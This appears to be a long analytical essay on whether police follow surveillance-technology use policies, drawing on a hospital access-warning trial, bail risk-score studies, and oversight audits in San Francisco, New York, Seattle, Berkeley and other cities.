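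The experiment closest to a plate reader search took place in a large academic medical center. Its rules barred staff from opening the records of relatives, coworkers, friends or other acquaintances without written authorization. Between January and July 2018, monitoring software flagged 444 employees who had opened the record of a patient they were not treating and had no permission to see. On the night they were flagged, the hospital emailed 219 of them to say that they had opened a patient's record without a known work-related purpose and that this was a privacy violation. The other 225 received no message.

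Jiang, Culbertson and Bai (2022), in *Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees’ Unauthorized Access*, report that four of the 219 employees warned by email (2 percent) repeated the unauthorized access by the end of July. Of the 225 who got no email, 90 (40 percent) did so, committing 326 further violations in total. The hospital disciplined nobody until the trial was over, so the lower rate among warned employees came from the email and any punishment they thought might follow.

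One of the researchers, Nick Culbertson, had a commercial interest in this result. He was chief executive and co-founder of Protenus, a company that sells software for detecting improper access to patient records. DecenTrialz, a site that lists clinical trials, names Protenus as the study's lead sponsor. The write-up is also careless. Its title page calls the trial nonrandomized, but its methods section says that employees were "randomly selected" for the email, and the statistical paragraph describes a comparison of Medicaid costs that is clearly from another paper. If somebody chose which employees to warn, they could have picked those least likely to offend again. The exact figures are therefore somewhat doubtful, but only a very lopsided selection would produce a gap of 2 percent against 40.

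Of the 326 repeat violations, 313 involved the same patient as the employee's original violation. These employees were apparently interested in a particular person, like an officer who keeps checking an ex-wife's plate. The written rule had not stopped them, but an email showing that someone had seen what they did stopped nearly all of them. A forbidden search is unlikely to have consequences partly because people rarely look at the entries, and the software had raised the chance that anybody looks at an entry from a few percent to nearly certain.

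The trial covered only people the software had already caught, so it can't show whether the emails would discourage a first violation. It would also have missed anyone who responded to the warning by asking a colleague to open the record. A hospital can also check access against a list of who is treating whom, but a police department has no equally good list of who has a legitimate interest in a license plate.

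### Judges who can overrule the score

Judges have a long record of working with rules that they may lawfully set aside. In Kentucky, a judge decides within minutes, usually on a phone call, whether an arrested person must pay money to leave jail before trial. The judge hears a risk score that predicts whether the person will miss court or be rearrested. In June 2011, a new law made release without money bail the default for people with low or moderate scores. Judges could depart from it if they gave a reason, according to Albright's slides on the law, *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score*.

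The Intercept (2020) reported that more than half of the initial improvement had disappeared by the beginning of 2016, and that nobody oversaw how judges used the scores or penalized them for ignoring one. Although judges had to give a reason for overriding a score, a 2019 study, evidently Albright's, found that they were more likely to override a moderate score and set cash bail when the defendant was Black. Megan Stevenson, the first researcher to study the 2011 law, told The Intercept that judges took "moderate" to mean low risk for white defendants and higher risk for Black ones.

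But Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, found that the recommendation alone made judges 30 to 40 percent more likely to choose lenient bail in cases near the cut-off between moderate and high scores, where the lenient default stopped. People just below and just above the cut-off are nearly alike, so if the gap between how judges treated them widened after June 2011, the new law probably caused it. The law had also required judges to consider the scores, which some had not been doing, and Albright adjusted for that.

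Albright thinks the recommendation worked by shifting blame. If a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, the judge can point to the recommendation. A use policy may help an officer similarly. When another department asks for a search that the city forbids, an officer who would rather not run it can blame the policy and stay on good terms with the colleague who asked. Having this excuse does not restrain an officer who wants to run the search.

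Elsewhere, judges follow such advice selectively. In Virginia, the median judge diverted only about 40 percent of the offenders whom a risk tool recommended for diversion, according to the American Constitution Society (2018), a legal organization. Yet *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) found that Virginia's scores influenced judges, who gave longer sentences to people with higher scores and shorter ones to people with lower scores. *Ghosting the Machine* (Pruss, 2023), based on interviews with 23 judges and other court officials in Pennsylvania, found that judges overwhelmingly ignored a new sentencing score. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (Esthappan, 2025) reports that judges in four large US courts described using pretrial scores strategically to handle competing pressures.

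Outside attention can temporarily change how judges use the advice. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* covers bail judges who face competitive partisan elections. Just before an election, they were much more likely to follow a recommendation to detain a high-risk defendant, but they soon returned to their usual behavior. The rate at which defendants missed court or were rearrested hardly changed. Voters were evidently not checking whether judges used the tool well, and judges protected themselves against the mistake most likely to make the news.

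Kentucky later removed the judge from some cases. Between 2013 and 2017, the state phased in automatic release without bail for people with low risk scores who faced certain nonviolent misdemeanor charges. Albright (2025), in *No Money Bail, No Problems?*, estimates that the share who left jail with no bail conditions rose by 50 percentage points, more than tripling. Albright cites an increase of 11 points under another reform that left officials their discretion, though the comparison is rough because the two programs covered different defendants and places. Automatic release also raised the share of people who missed a court date by 3.3 points, and no judge could make an exception for someone who looked likely to miss theirs.

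### How much of this applies to a database search

The evidence from the judges and the Mesa officers suggests that a permissive rule mainly changes what undecided people do. Kentucky's rule changed judges' decisions in borderline cases, but Mesa's led to little recording by officers who had never wanted a camera. Mandatory rules worked better in Mesa and Phoenix, though officers still often broke them, and results from seven of the ten sites in the body camera trials show that a mandatory rule can lapse when commanders stop insisting on it. A city that tells its police to limit plate searches also depends on commanders to enforce the limit. Telling people that someone had noticed a specific violation produced the largest change, but that finding comes from one hospital and a study with a commercial sponsor.

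None of the camera percentages show how often officers break use restrictions. An officer can break an activation rule by forgetting to turn on the camera during a hectic encounter. Use restrictions should be easier to follow because they only require officers to refrain from something, such as running a forbidden plate search. But violations are also harder to detect, because an improper search leaves no gap in the record, whereas a missing video often comes to light when a prosecutor or complainant asks for it.

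The hospital result should apply best to officers who look up people they know, since colleagues would find those searches shameful. A warning could still work on officers who run searches as favors for other agencies, because some may not know their city forbids it, but the hospital trial is not evidence of that.

A police department could run a similar experiment cheaply. An auditor could flag plate searches that match no case, then randomly choose which officers to warn the same night and which to warn a month later. Comparing the two groups during that month would show the warning's effect. Every flagged officer would eventually be warned, which is an improvement on the hospital's design, where the staff who were not warned opened patients' records another 326 times. Software vendors should not run the experiment.

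## Audits of whether cities carried out their ordinances: San Francisco and New York

An oversight ordinance requires a department to write a use policy for each tool, publish the policy or put it to a vote, and later report on the tool. Officers have no limits to follow until the department writes that policy. San Francisco and New York both require regular audits by law. The auditors learned a good deal about the paperwork but very little about how anyone used the tools.

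### San Francisco's missing policies

San Francisco's 2019 ordinance gave departments until the end of August that year to list the surveillance technology they already owned, and until December 27 to propose a use policy for each item to the Board of Supervisors, the city's council. The board adopted its first policy in July 2021.

*The City Should Consider Risk-Based Monitoring of Surveillance Technology* (2025), an audit by the San Francisco Controller's Office, covers how the departments did over the following years. The Controller is the city's chief financial officer and auditor. To test the approval procedure, the auditors picked 11 of the 22 departments that had approved policies and examined one technology in each. To test annual reporting, they picked 12 departments and again examined one technology in each. Both were convenience samples, not drawn at random, so the results describe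 those cases and can't be used to estimate a citywide rate.

According to the auditors' summary of the law, the Controller is supposed to audit departments' use of surveillance technology every year. This audit tested whether departments had followed the ordinance's procedures, and its listed methods do not include reviewing search logs or other records of use.

By August 2024, San Francisco had approved 53 use policies. Another 31 technologies that departments were already using when the law passed still had none, and 22 of these belonged to the police, including GPS trackers and reconnaissance robots. The police did have approved policies for plate readers, surveillance cameras and ShotSpotter, a system that listens for gunshots. This count is more reliable than the samples because it comes from the city's full inventories, though departments supplied the entries and could have left some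 out. The auditors do not say how many of the 53 approved policies were for the police, so the count doesn't prove that the police were slower than other departments. The Committee on Information Technology, which guides departments through the procedure, blamed the delays on short staffing, uneven capacity in the departments and the pandemic.

The ordinance also made delay easy. A department may keep using a technology it had in 2019 until the board approves or denies a policy for it, and the board cannot vote until the department submits one. A department that never submits a policy can therefore keep the tool indefinitely. Departments normally have a reason to submit policies for new purchases, because they must wait for the vote before using them, but a vote on an older tool can only bring new limits. The advocacy group Secure Justice began legal action over the missing police policies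 in July 2024, a few months after voters passed Proposition E, which gave the police a similar grace period for new tools.

The district attorney and the sheriff are exempt on other grounds. California treats both as county offices, and state law bars cities from making laws that would interfere with their investigations or prosecutions. Each office only has to send a letter explaining how compliance would interfere with its work. The district attorney has exempted 26 technologies and the sheriff 22, and together these are almost as many as have approved policies. The auditors list face recognition software among both offices' exempt technologies, although the ordinance otherwise bans its use.

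According to the letters, published policies would help criminals avoid detection. That concern is reasonable for some details, but the result is odd, because a GPS tracker needs an approved policy if the police or a probation department uses it but not if the sheriff does. The auditors proposed keeping the sensitive parts confidential while still requiring a policy and regular reports, which would address the concern.

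### Reports that nobody checks

San Francisco has no independent monitor. The technology committee advises departments, but the law gives it no authority to check whether they handle emergencies, complaints and publication properly. It received no extra money for the ordinance and assigned one full-time employee to administer it. Nearby San Jose, a city of similar size, had four full-time employees and one part-time employee on its privacy and AI team.

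Departments had submitted all 12 annual reports in the sample on time, but some were nearly empty. The Fire Department reported only that its drones had "been used according to policy". The homelessness department wrote that its security camera had effectively kept shelter clients safe, but gave no data. The police reported the number of gunshot detection alerts but not how many were real. San Jose, in its 2023 report on the same kind of system, classed 64 percent of alerts as correct and 19 percent as false.

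The Fire Department's statement may be true, but no one outside the department was responsible for checking it. Departments also investigate complaints that they broke the ordinance and disclose them in their own reports, so if a department leaves one out, the board and the public have no way to know.

Departments that use a tool without a policy under the ordinance's emergency exception must stop within seven days and report to the board within 60 days. The police filed four of six such reports on time and the other two 8 and 45 days late. The department attributed the first delay to being new to the procedure and the second to staff being unsure whether the rule covered the incident. The auditors accepted both explanations. They could examine only reports posted online, and only the police had posted any. These figures therefore cover only the emergencies the police chose to report, and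 nobody keeps a list of emergency uses that would show whether any went unreported.

The auditors made six recommendations. The board rejected the first, which was to amend the ordinance so that the city could match its scrutiny to the risk of each tool. At present, a device that anonymously counts visitors to a park goes through the same process as a drone that can recognize faces. The board replied that the committee already took a risk-based approach in practice, which is hard to reconcile with its statement in the same reply that the city treats all surveillance technologies as risky for the sake of consistency.

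The City Administrator, who oversees the committee, accepted the other five. In September 2025 the administrator named the committee as the body that can issue standards and guidance under the ordinance. A decision on whether to also give it enough staff for monitoring was due by June 2026. The board had already reduced how often departments must report. Since December 2024, each department has had to file one combined report every two years instead of one a year for each technology.

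Still, San Francisco residents can now read 53 use policies that did not exist before 2019, and the city has published an inventory of its surveillance tools. Because the law required that inventory, anyone can count the policies that are missing. The audit gives good reason to believe that the ordinance changed what departments disclose, at least outside the exempt offices. It provides no evidence on whether officers with access to the plate reader database use it only for approved purposes.

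### New York's generic policies

New York's law went further on audits, although it is otherwise weaker because the council cannot reject a tool. The Public Oversight of Surveillance Technology (POST) Act requires the New York City Police Department (NYPD) to publish an "impact and use policy" at least 90 days before it uses a new tool, take public comments for 45 days and then issue a final version. It also requires the Inspector General for the NYPD, an outside office in the city's Department of Investigation, to check every year whether the police follow those policies and to describe any known or suspected violations. If the Inspector General had done what the law describes, New York would have had the best evidence of any American city on whether agencies follow use restrictions.

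The New York City Department of Investigation's *An Assessment of NYPD's Response to the POST Act* (2022), the first report under the law, covers the 36 policies that the police published in final form in April 2021. The inspector general's staff concluded that most of the policies were too general to measure anyone's conduct against. They therefore could not carry out the required audit of use, and instead wrote 15 recommendations meant to make such audits possible later.

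To show how generic the policies were, the inspector general's staff took the one for plate readers and looked for its wording in the rest. The passage on rules for use recurred, word for word or nearly so, in 83 percent of the 36 policies, the passage on access by outside agencies in 67 percent, and the one on internal audits in 64 percent. Only the description of what the technology does was specific to plate readers. Shared wording isn't always a fault, as the inspector general acknowledged, because some rules are the same for every tool. A password requirement, for example, can apply equally to a camera and a database. But much of the shared wording was also vague.

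### Why nobody can audit a vague rule

To find violations, an auditor needs a record of the searches officers ran and a rule that some searches would break. New York's 2021 policy allowed plate readers only for "legitimate law enforcement purposes". If an officer looked up where a car had been over the past month and typed "investigation" as the reason, an auditor could not call the search a breach, since almost anything an officer would describe as police work fits the policy's wording. If the policy had instead allowed searches covering a month only in felony cases with an open case number, the auditor could look up the case and find out in a few minutes whether the search was allowed.

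Even the vague rule forbids some searches, such as tracking an ex-wife, although the log may not reveal them. It doesn't prohibit the far more common doubtful searches, such as one done as a favor for another agency or an extended search on someone barely connected to a case, so an audit would find no violation.

The policies had the same weakness on data sharing. All 36 used the same wording to allow local, state and federal agencies limited access to police systems "on a case-by-case basis" under written agreements, but none named the agencies. A list would make access by any other agency an easily spotted breach, but without one, any agency's access complies as long as an agreement exists.

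The policy let the police keep plate data for five years, but it also set periods ranging from one year to forever for "case investigation records" without explaining when plate data become part of such a record. If an auditor found a six-year-old entry, the police could say it belonged to a case.

The department also lacked records. Its staff ran face recognition searches through a portal belonging to a federal drug-enforcement program, and the program, not the police, held many of the details of each search. The department had no policy for reviewing past searches. Staff sometimes edited a photograph before searching, in some cases with Microsoft Paint. They kept the edited image but no log of the changes, although careless editing can lead to a false match. For a tool that searches social media, the department kept no history of what investigators had done and did not know whether the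 vendor kept one, so even a precise policy for that tool would have been impossible to audit.

The inspector general reviewed the complaints that the Department of Investigation received in 2021 and found none alleging a breach of a use policy. That is weak evidence of compliance, because people seldom learn of a search.

The inspector general nevertheless found that the police had "largely complied" with the act. The act required each policy to address ten topics, and every policy did. Members of the public pointed out that the draft policies used the terms "artificial intelligence" and "machine learning" without defining them, and that no standard definition existed. The police responded by deleting the terms, which was legal because the act does not require the policies to mention AI.

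The act led the department to publish descriptions of 36 kinds of technology. The inspector general judged the description of plate readers clear and complete. It discloses, for instance, that some staff can search a national commercial database of plate records as well as records from the city's own cameras. According to the social media policy, investigators could see only what was public or what users' privacy settings allowed. The inspector general found this accurate but incomplete, because officers also used fake accounts to get people to give them access.

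The inspector general's office also checked a claim about human review, the safeguard that Green criticizes. In the face recognition policy, the police cited a federal study as suggesting that human reviewers could reduce the software's errors. The office found that human review was explicitly outside the study's scope.

### New tools under old policies

The NYPD wrote policies for groups of similar tools rather than for each tool. It argued that this helped it meet a 180-day deadline and left officers with fewer repetitive policies to memorize. The second reason has some merit, given Lipsky's account of staff with too many rules to follow.

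But grouping also let the police start using any new tool that fell under an existing policy at once, without the notice, 90-day wait and public comment that the act requires. The best-known example is Digidog, a four-legged robot with cameras and microphones, which the police covered under their policy on "situational awareness cameras".

In 2023 the New York police introduced five more tools, including a security robot, a new version of Digidog and a device that fires GPS trackers onto moving cars. They wrote no new policies, but added notes to existing ones for four of the tools. They did nothing for the new Digidog, which they considered already covered. In the New York City Department of Investigation's *DOI's Office of the Inspector General for the NYPD (OIG-NYPD) Issues Report* (2024), published that May, the inspector general agreed that notes were the right form for the four tools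 but found that they left out required information. The inspector general also held that Digidog needed its own policy.

The department accepted five of the report's seven recommendations and rejected the other two because the act did not explicitly require them. One of the rejected recommendations asked the police to explain in each policy how they track a tool's use and make sure that it follows the policy. In effect, the department's position was that the law required it to publish its rules but not to explain how it checks that officers follow them.

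### What happened when a rule was specific

The third report, the New York City Department of Investigation's *DOI's Office of the Inspector General for the New York City Police* (2024), was published in December and covered drones. According to the report, NYPD drones flew more than 4,000 missions in the year before it appeared. The drone policy clearly required a single technical support unit to operate and supervise every flight, but the inspector general found that at least five other parts of the department, including the Transit Bureau and the Counterterrorism Division, had been running their own drones without that unit's involvement.

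The policy also left out several of the drones' abilities, such as fully autonomous flight, three-dimensional mapping and an attachment for breaking windows. The inspector general could not determine whether flights had stuck to the permitted purposes, the most important question, because the department had supplied flight records only for the Transit Bureau. The permitted purposes were loose because the policy listed specific ones, such as search and rescue, and then added a general allowance for public safety, emergency or other situations with the approval of the Chief of Department, the highest-ranking uniformed officer.

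The drone finding supports the argument about vague rules by showing that a specific rule can be checked. Because the policy said who may fly a drone, an outsider could establish that the wrong people were flying them. The remedy was rather weak. All ten recommendations were to update the policy, and the first was to have it acknowledge that other units fly drones. The NYPD (2025) accepted all ten in a letter from its deputy commissioner for legal matters, dated March 20, 2025. The department did not explain how the rule came to be ignored and mentioned no discipline. Spreading drones across several units may well be sensible, but the department broke its rule and then rewrote it to match what officers were already doing, without a council vote.

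By the date of that letter, the inspector general had made 32 recommendations in the three reports. The table counts a recommendation as accepted even if the police agreed to it only in principle.

| Report | Subject | Recommendations | Accepted | Rejected | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | All 36 use policies | 15 | 2 | 11 | 2 |
| May 2024 | Five tools introduced in 2023 | 7 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
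| December 2024 | Drones | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

The acceptance rate rose partly because the requests became easier. The 2022 report asked the police to name every agency that gets their data and to set up a system to track that sharing, while the drone report asked for corrections to a single document. The department also did not always act quickly on what it had agreed to do. It promised a separate Digidog policy in August 2024 but had not published one when the New York City Department of Investigation's *DOI's Office of the Inspector General for the New York City Police* (2025) came out the following April.

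### The council rewrites the law

Complaints at a council hearing in February 2025 were much the same as in 2022, according to citymeetings.nyc's *Recent reports and ongoing challenges in NYPD's compliance with the POST Act* (2025): vague policies, missing details about who can see the data, and single policies that cover several technologies. In May the council passed Local Law 56, which amended the act to require the police to publish a policy for each distinct technology, record every time they give surveillance data to an outside body, and audit their own face recognition unit.

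By early February 2026 the police had rewritten all their policies and moved Digidog to a policy on tactical robots. The New York City Department of Investigation's *DOI's Office of the Inspector General for the New York City Police* (2026), that year's annual report, gives the status of the 15 recommendations from 2022. The police had fully carried out six, partly carried out three and accepted two in principle. They were still considering one and continued to reject three, down from 11 before the rewrite.

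The department changed very little in response to three years of recommendations, but it mostly complied within months once the amendment required the changes. This fits the reason the police had given for some of their refusals, that the act did not require what the inspector general wanted. A council that wants specific policies can probably get them by writing the details into the law.

The six completed recommendations concern the policies themselves, lists of technologies, and written guidelines for editing photographs. The police have accepted only in principle the two that would create records of how they use the technology: a system for tracking shared data and regular audits of face recognition searches. The inspector general's label "implemented" can mean only that a written rule exists. For example, in October 2023 the police issued written instructions for notifying parents when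 they add a minor to the Criminal Group Database, a list of alleged gang members that officers can search, and the inspector general marked that recommendation as implemented. The office later found that the police had added minors without sending the notifications, and it withdrew the label.

That is the clearest case in the New York reports of an outside body comparing a specific rule with actual practice, and the police had broken the rule. One case can't show how often this happens, but it shows that such checks are possible when the rule is clear and the reviewer can find out what staff did. In 2024 the office also began receiving a random sample of the database's records each year. An audit of plate searches would need the same kind of access.

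By April 2026 the inspector general had not published an audit of any technology against the rewritten policies. The law calls for an audit of the use policies every year, but the two investigative reports from 2025 dealt with police executives' social media posts and the gang database. The office said that the police had given it all the information it requested for its open investigations, so lack of access does not seem to have been the obstacle.

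Short staffing may have limited oversight of the NYPD. The Streetsblog news article *Mayor Mamdani Has Not Staffed Up NYPD Oversight Office* (2026) reported that the office had shrunk from as many as 37 people in 2017 to three by August 2025 and had since recovered to ten. Its head resigned in December 2025, and five months later the city had not named a permanent successor. The office had five open cases, down from about two dozen. City Hall was aiming for a staff of 15, compared with the 43 that the city budgeted when the office opened in 2014. With 15, each employee would oversee about 2,400 officers, compared with 667 in Chicago.

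## Reviews of whether officers kept to the use policies: Seattle, Berkeley and San Jose

New York's inspector general could not audit how the police used their tools because most of the use policies were too vague to violate. Seattle's inspector general has a similar duty and has checked, one technology at a time, whether officers followed the rules. These reviews are probably the fullest test of an independent monitor under any American surveillance ordinance. In Berkeley, however, the police audit their own use of license plate readers.

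### Seattle's yearly reviews

Chapter 14.18 of the Seattle Municipal Code governs how city departments acquire surveillance technology. It requires the Office of Inspector General, a civilian office separate from the police, to review the police department's use of its tools every year. The Seattle Office of Inspector General's *Consolidated Risk Surveillance Usage Review 2024* (2025) lists the six areas that the reviews cover:

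- how often the police use the tool, and in what patterns
- how often they share its data, and in what patterns
- how well they protect people's information
- real or possible effects on civil liberties, including any that fall more heavily on disadvantaged groups
- internal audits, concerns from residents and misconduct complaints
- annual costs

In a full review, the office checks whether the department complied with its internal policies, state and local law, and the "surveillance impact report" that the police publish for each tool.

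The law requires a review every year, but the Seattle Office of Inspector General hasn't always completed one. *OIG Reports*, the office's catalog, lists reviews of use in 2018 and 2019, both published in 2020. In November 2020 the office issued an alert letter whose title refers to "systemic risks to compliance" with the surveillance chapter. The next surveillance review came out in April 2023, and none covers 2020. The office then published ten single-technology reviews in 2023, ten in 2024 and three in 2025. New York's inspector general also fell behind on a yearly duty, so ordering an annual review doesn't guarantee that a city council will get one.

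Reviews are also somewhat less effective when they come late. The office's review of helicopter cameras for 2021 came out in April 2023, so an officer who broke a rule in 2021 could have gone on breaking it for more than a year.

### Tools that an officer has to ask for

Seattle's police seem to have followed the rules on some of their most intrusive equipment. In its latest full reviews, the office found that officers had proper authorization every time they deployed a tracking device or extracted data from a phone or computer. It also found that every use of a hidden audio recorder was consistent with the state's privacy act.

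An investigator who wants one of these tools normally has to go through the department's Technical and Electronic Support Unit. The unit checks the officer's authority, which for a tracker means a warrant or a consent agreement. It also has to satisfy itself that no other way of getting the evidence is more feasible. Its staff then install the tracker, manage the data and hand the results to the investigator. (The unit that investigates child sexual exploitation has a separate approval process for some tools and extracts data from devices itself.)

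A second person looks at nearly every use before it happens, whereas someone reviewing a plate reader database might read one entry in 20 afterwards. This is practical because the numbers are small. In 2024 the unit reported 68 deployments of trackers, 31 of audio recorders and 315 of the phone and computer tools. Judges issue the warrants, so a reviewer also has a record that the police did not create.

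Checking whether a search was authorized covers less than checking how the data was used, though. A reviewer can learn from a warrant that a judge allowed a detective to copy a phone, but not where the copy went next.

### Plate searches without a reason

An officer with access to Seattle's plate reader database could search it without anyone else's approval, but department policy required a case number and a justification for each search. The inspector general's office reviewed the searches from 2023 and found that about 37 percent lacked the required documentation.

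This fits the prediction, from research on front-line staff, that officers will give only as much of a reason as the system accepts. The policy required both items, but the software evidently let officers search without them. The audit's standard also matters, because an auditor who accepted any entry might have reported a much better figure.

The office added that it had found no evidence that the searches affected civil liberties. That is only mildly reassuring, because a search logged without a case number or a reason leaves little evidence of anything. Still, the system was small at the time. Only 11 patrol cars carried the readers, few people could access the database, and it kept scans for 90 days.

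In October 2024 the police acquired a license to use the video cameras already in their patrol cars as plate readers across the whole fleet, at $357,000 a year. Licensing for the smaller, older system cost about $5,400 in 2023. The review with the 37 percent figure came out on December 12, two months after the police acquired the larger system.

### What the reviewers took on trust

In December 2024 the office began to group technologies it had already reviewed and considered lower risk into one report. For these it surveys the police department's own experts and consults the department's data. The edition on 2024 covers ten technologies. The office said it had not verified what the police told it, although their statements were consistent with its earlier findings.

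That edition's statement that the police never invoked an emergency to extract data from a phone in 2024 is therefore the department's own account, published in the inspector general's report. Matching scrutiny to the risk of each tool, as San Francisco's auditors also wanted their city to do, is a reasonable use of a limited staff. The robots that Seattle's SWAT team sends into dangerous buildings hardly need a yearly test. But the consolidated edition also covers trackers and phone extraction, and a survey of the people who run the approval process for those tools would be a poor way to detect lapses in it.

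Even a full review could not answer some questions about use and data sharing. The King County Sheriff's Office, not the Seattle police, operates the helicopter that supports patrols. The helicopter assisted Seattle officers in 134 incidents in 2024, but the inspector general's office concluded that it was not feasible to determine how often the crew had used its camera, which can track people by their body heat. The support unit gives its extractions to the investigating officer and deletes its own copy, and it could not say whether the officer later passed the material to another agency.

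The office had asked the police to close that gap. As of January 2025, eight of its recommendations on the technologies in the consolidated review remained open. Four of the eight were to set up a way to track outside sharing, for hidden cameras, audio recorders, trackers and phone extractions. The latest reviews of three of those tools had come out only the month before, so the delay is less serious than it looks. In 2025 the police reported that they had acquired software that logs each time a phone extraction is shared.

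Two older recommendations concerned the pole-mounted cameras that SWAT officers use to look into a building before they enter. The city's documents call them cameras "without recording", but some models can record. The office wanted the police either to correct the impact report or to disable the recording feature, which would have enforced the limit technically instead of relying on a promise. A year and a half after the relevant review, the police had done neither.

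The office had also recommended that the police, when deciding where to send the cars with plate readers, consider whether they were collecting more data on some groups than on others. It closed that recommendation when every patrol car got a reader. The question surely still applies, since patrol cars don't spend equal time in every neighborhood.

The office did find a clear breach of another rule. Seattle has a separate ordinance on police intelligence files, and department policy requires the police to send video of protected demonstrations to the criminal intelligence unit. The Seattle Office of Inspector General's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) found that the police had not done so for one demonstration but had otherwise complied with the ordinance. As with New York's drones, the rule was specific enough for an outsider to establish that the police had broken it.

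In September 2025, a federal court ended its 13 years of supervision of the Seattle police under a settlement with the Justice Department. The annual report credits those years with work on force, crisis response and crowds, so the change does not remove a check on surveillance in particular. The inspector general's office has taken over the court monitor's duties, with a team of four analysts and a supervisor for compliance and policy. From 2026 it must also review a new network of street cameras and the software of a "real-time crime center". The office now has no backing from outside the city if the police put off its recommendations.

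### What Berkeley's police found in July 2025

Berkeley's network of 52 Flock Safety plate reader cameras became fully operational in early 2025. The use policy forbids sharing the data for federal immigration enforcement and requires an audit twice a year. The police department's own strategic planning and accountability manager did the first audit, which covered searches between January and June 2025. The city attached the audit to that year's surveillance report. *Regular Meeting Agenda Packet Supplemental #1* (2025), from the Berkeley Police Accountability Board, the city's civilian police oversight body, reproduces the report.

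The manager reported that Berkeley's own officers had followed the policy in every search. Outside agencies had given a permitted reason 99.81 percent of the time. The other 0.19 percent were searches that mentioned federal agencies. One contained "ICE", for Immigration and Customs Enforcement, and two contained "CBP", for Customs and Border Protection. All three came through "statewide lookup", a Flock feature that let officers elsewhere in California search every participating agency's cameras at once. None targeted Berkeley specifically, and no federal or out-of-state agency had searched the network directly.

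The manager declined to call these searches violations, because a word in the reason field does not prove what a search was for. For example, five searches containing "DHS" turned out to refer to the police of Desert Hot Springs, a city in Southern California, not the Department of Homeland Security. But settling the matter required asking the agencies that typed "ICE" and "CBP" what they had been doing, and the published audit does not name those agencies or mention asking them.

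The method also explains the perfect score for Berkeley's officers. The manager looked for forbidden uses by searching the log for words associated with them and confirming that each entry had a case number, a reason or both. An officer who looked up an ex-wife and typed "investigation" would pass. Seattle's policy required both a case number and a justification, so Berkeley's 100 percent and Seattle's 63 percent come from different tests. The audit also did not give the total number of searches, so 0.19 percent could mean about eight searches out of 4,000 or 475 out of 250,000.

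### Who knew, and when

Joshua Cayetano, the Board's chair, wrote to the other members about the audit on November 4, 2025, six days before the city council was due to consider the annual report. Cayetano had no doubt that an outside agency had violated the department's policy by searching the data for immigration enforcement purposes, but the chair's larger complaint was about timing.

As Cayetano understood it, the police had identified the searches in July. That same month, they asked the council to approve a contract with Flock for a different set of cameras, which was on the council's July 22 agenda. They assured the council in writing that state law and Flock's terms ruled out sharing for immigration enforcement. The Board had sent the council a letter about data security problems in other cities, but according to Cayetano, the police still did not mention, in their papers or at the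 hearing, what they had found in Berkeley's own logs. The chair called them "less than forthcoming".

The council did follow one piece of the Board's advice. It agreed to audit the new cameras under the same procedure as the plate readers, apparently without knowing what the first plate reader audit had found.

The department's account mostly covers its response to the searches. On the chief's orders, it cut off every agency outside the nine Bay Area counties and Sacramento County and turned off statewide lookup. It had disabled nationwide lookup before the cameras went live. It now suspends any agency whose stated reason for a search looks improper until that agency explains itself in writing. The department reported that no search since those changes had mentioned ICE, CBP or any other federal immigration agency. The published documents do not explain why the July presentation left the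 matter out.

The department took these substantial steps before the Board or the council had pressed it on those searches. It looked, found a problem, fixed the setting that had allowed it and eventually published the result, and to that extent self-reporting worked. But the department controlled the timing, and it disclosed the problem only after the council had dealt with the cameras. The fall to zero is also ambiguous, because an officer who knows that typing "ICE" will end the agency's access can type something else.

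Cayetano found a second omission in the same annual report. Berkeley's ordinance requires a summary of every complaint that the city receives about surveillance technology. The police reported none because they had counted only complaints to their own internal affairs bureau. The Board had received complaints in cases where officers turned body cameras on late, switched them off early or muted the sound. The chair conceded that people who complain rarely know about such lapses, since they usually can't see the footage.

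Cayetano proposed faster notice of possible breaches, naming the agencies involved, and writing the new controls into the use policy. By March 2026 the police also wanted to put drones, fixed cameras and private video feeds on Flock's platform. The Berkeley Police Accountability Board's *Police Accountability Board Recommendations to Council* (2026) asked the council to delay the contract and to require audits of the access logs at least monthly, with the results sent to the Board. In April the Berkeley Police Accountability Board (2026) wrote that it did not know whether anyone had addressed the points it raised in March, so it was far from having the access that an independent monitor needs.

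### Checkers inside city hall

San Jose's privacy staff work inside the city government. The city reported error rates for its gunshot alerts, which San Francisco's police did not do for their own system. These rates measure the system's accuracy, so they can help a council decide whether a tool is worth the money, but not whether officers followed its use policy.

A city office can be independent of the police department, and it meets the basic test for a monitor if it can open the search log without asking the police. But a privacy officer who answers to the same manager as the police chief may find it harder to write a letter like Cayetano's. In Berkeley, the annual report with the 99.81 percent figure went to the council in the city manager's name, and the objection about timing came from a board outside the manager's chain of command.

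In Austin, Texas, a risk management unit in the police department audited the city's trial of license plate readers every quarter, and the city auditor then checked the unit's work. The Austin Office of the City Auditor's *APD License Plate Reader* found that the unit had generally reported accurate figures and ensured that officers complied with the policy. But some data were missing or late, and the contract with Flock needed changes to rule out unauthorized sharing. Swiatecki (2025), in *Audit flags oversight gaps in APD license plate reader pilot*, reported that the check covered the program's first nine months, from March to December 2024. It went to a council committee in May 2025, while members were deciding whether to continue the program, whereas Berkeley's council had no similar review to draw on in July.

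Checking the police department's audits takes less work than repeating them and catches careless work, but it will probably miss anything the audits were not designed to find. For example, an auditor who confirmed that Berkeley's keyword search was done correctly would not have found the officer who typed "investigation".

In Troy, New York, nobody outside the police had that role. City officials hoped a police-led audit of the Flock cameras would help settle their dispute over how to regulate them. When the audit came out in July 2026, they argued about whether it was sufficient (Ashley, 2026, *Rollout of Troy Flock camera audit leads to arguments, accusations*). Even an accurate audit may not persuade people who doubt the department that produced it.

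### Hired auditors

Other cities contract the work out. An audit of Pasadena, California's license plate readers found no misuse, according to Pasadena Now's *Audit Finds No Misuse of Pasadena Police Flock License Plate Reader System* (2026). It reported that searches were tied to legitimate police purposes and that no federal agency had accessed the system during the audit period. The article does not identify the auditor, which is what readers would most want to know to judge the findings. A month later, the police chief was due to present search totals and audit findings to the council's Public Safety Committee, according to Pasadena Now's *Police Chief to Update Public Safety Committee* (2026).

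In July 2026 Pasadena's independent police auditor, Teresa Magula of the consulting firm OIR Group, completed a separate review of the police department's compliance in its use of Flock. Magula has unimpeded access to complaints and misconduct investigations, but the auditor's recommendations are advisory, according to the website of the Pasadena Community Police Oversight Commission. The commission publicly tracks how the police respond to each recommendation. When presenting an earlier review of car chases, Magula said that "people get prickly" about the word "audit," so the auditor avoids it for this kind of work (Pasadena Now, 2025).

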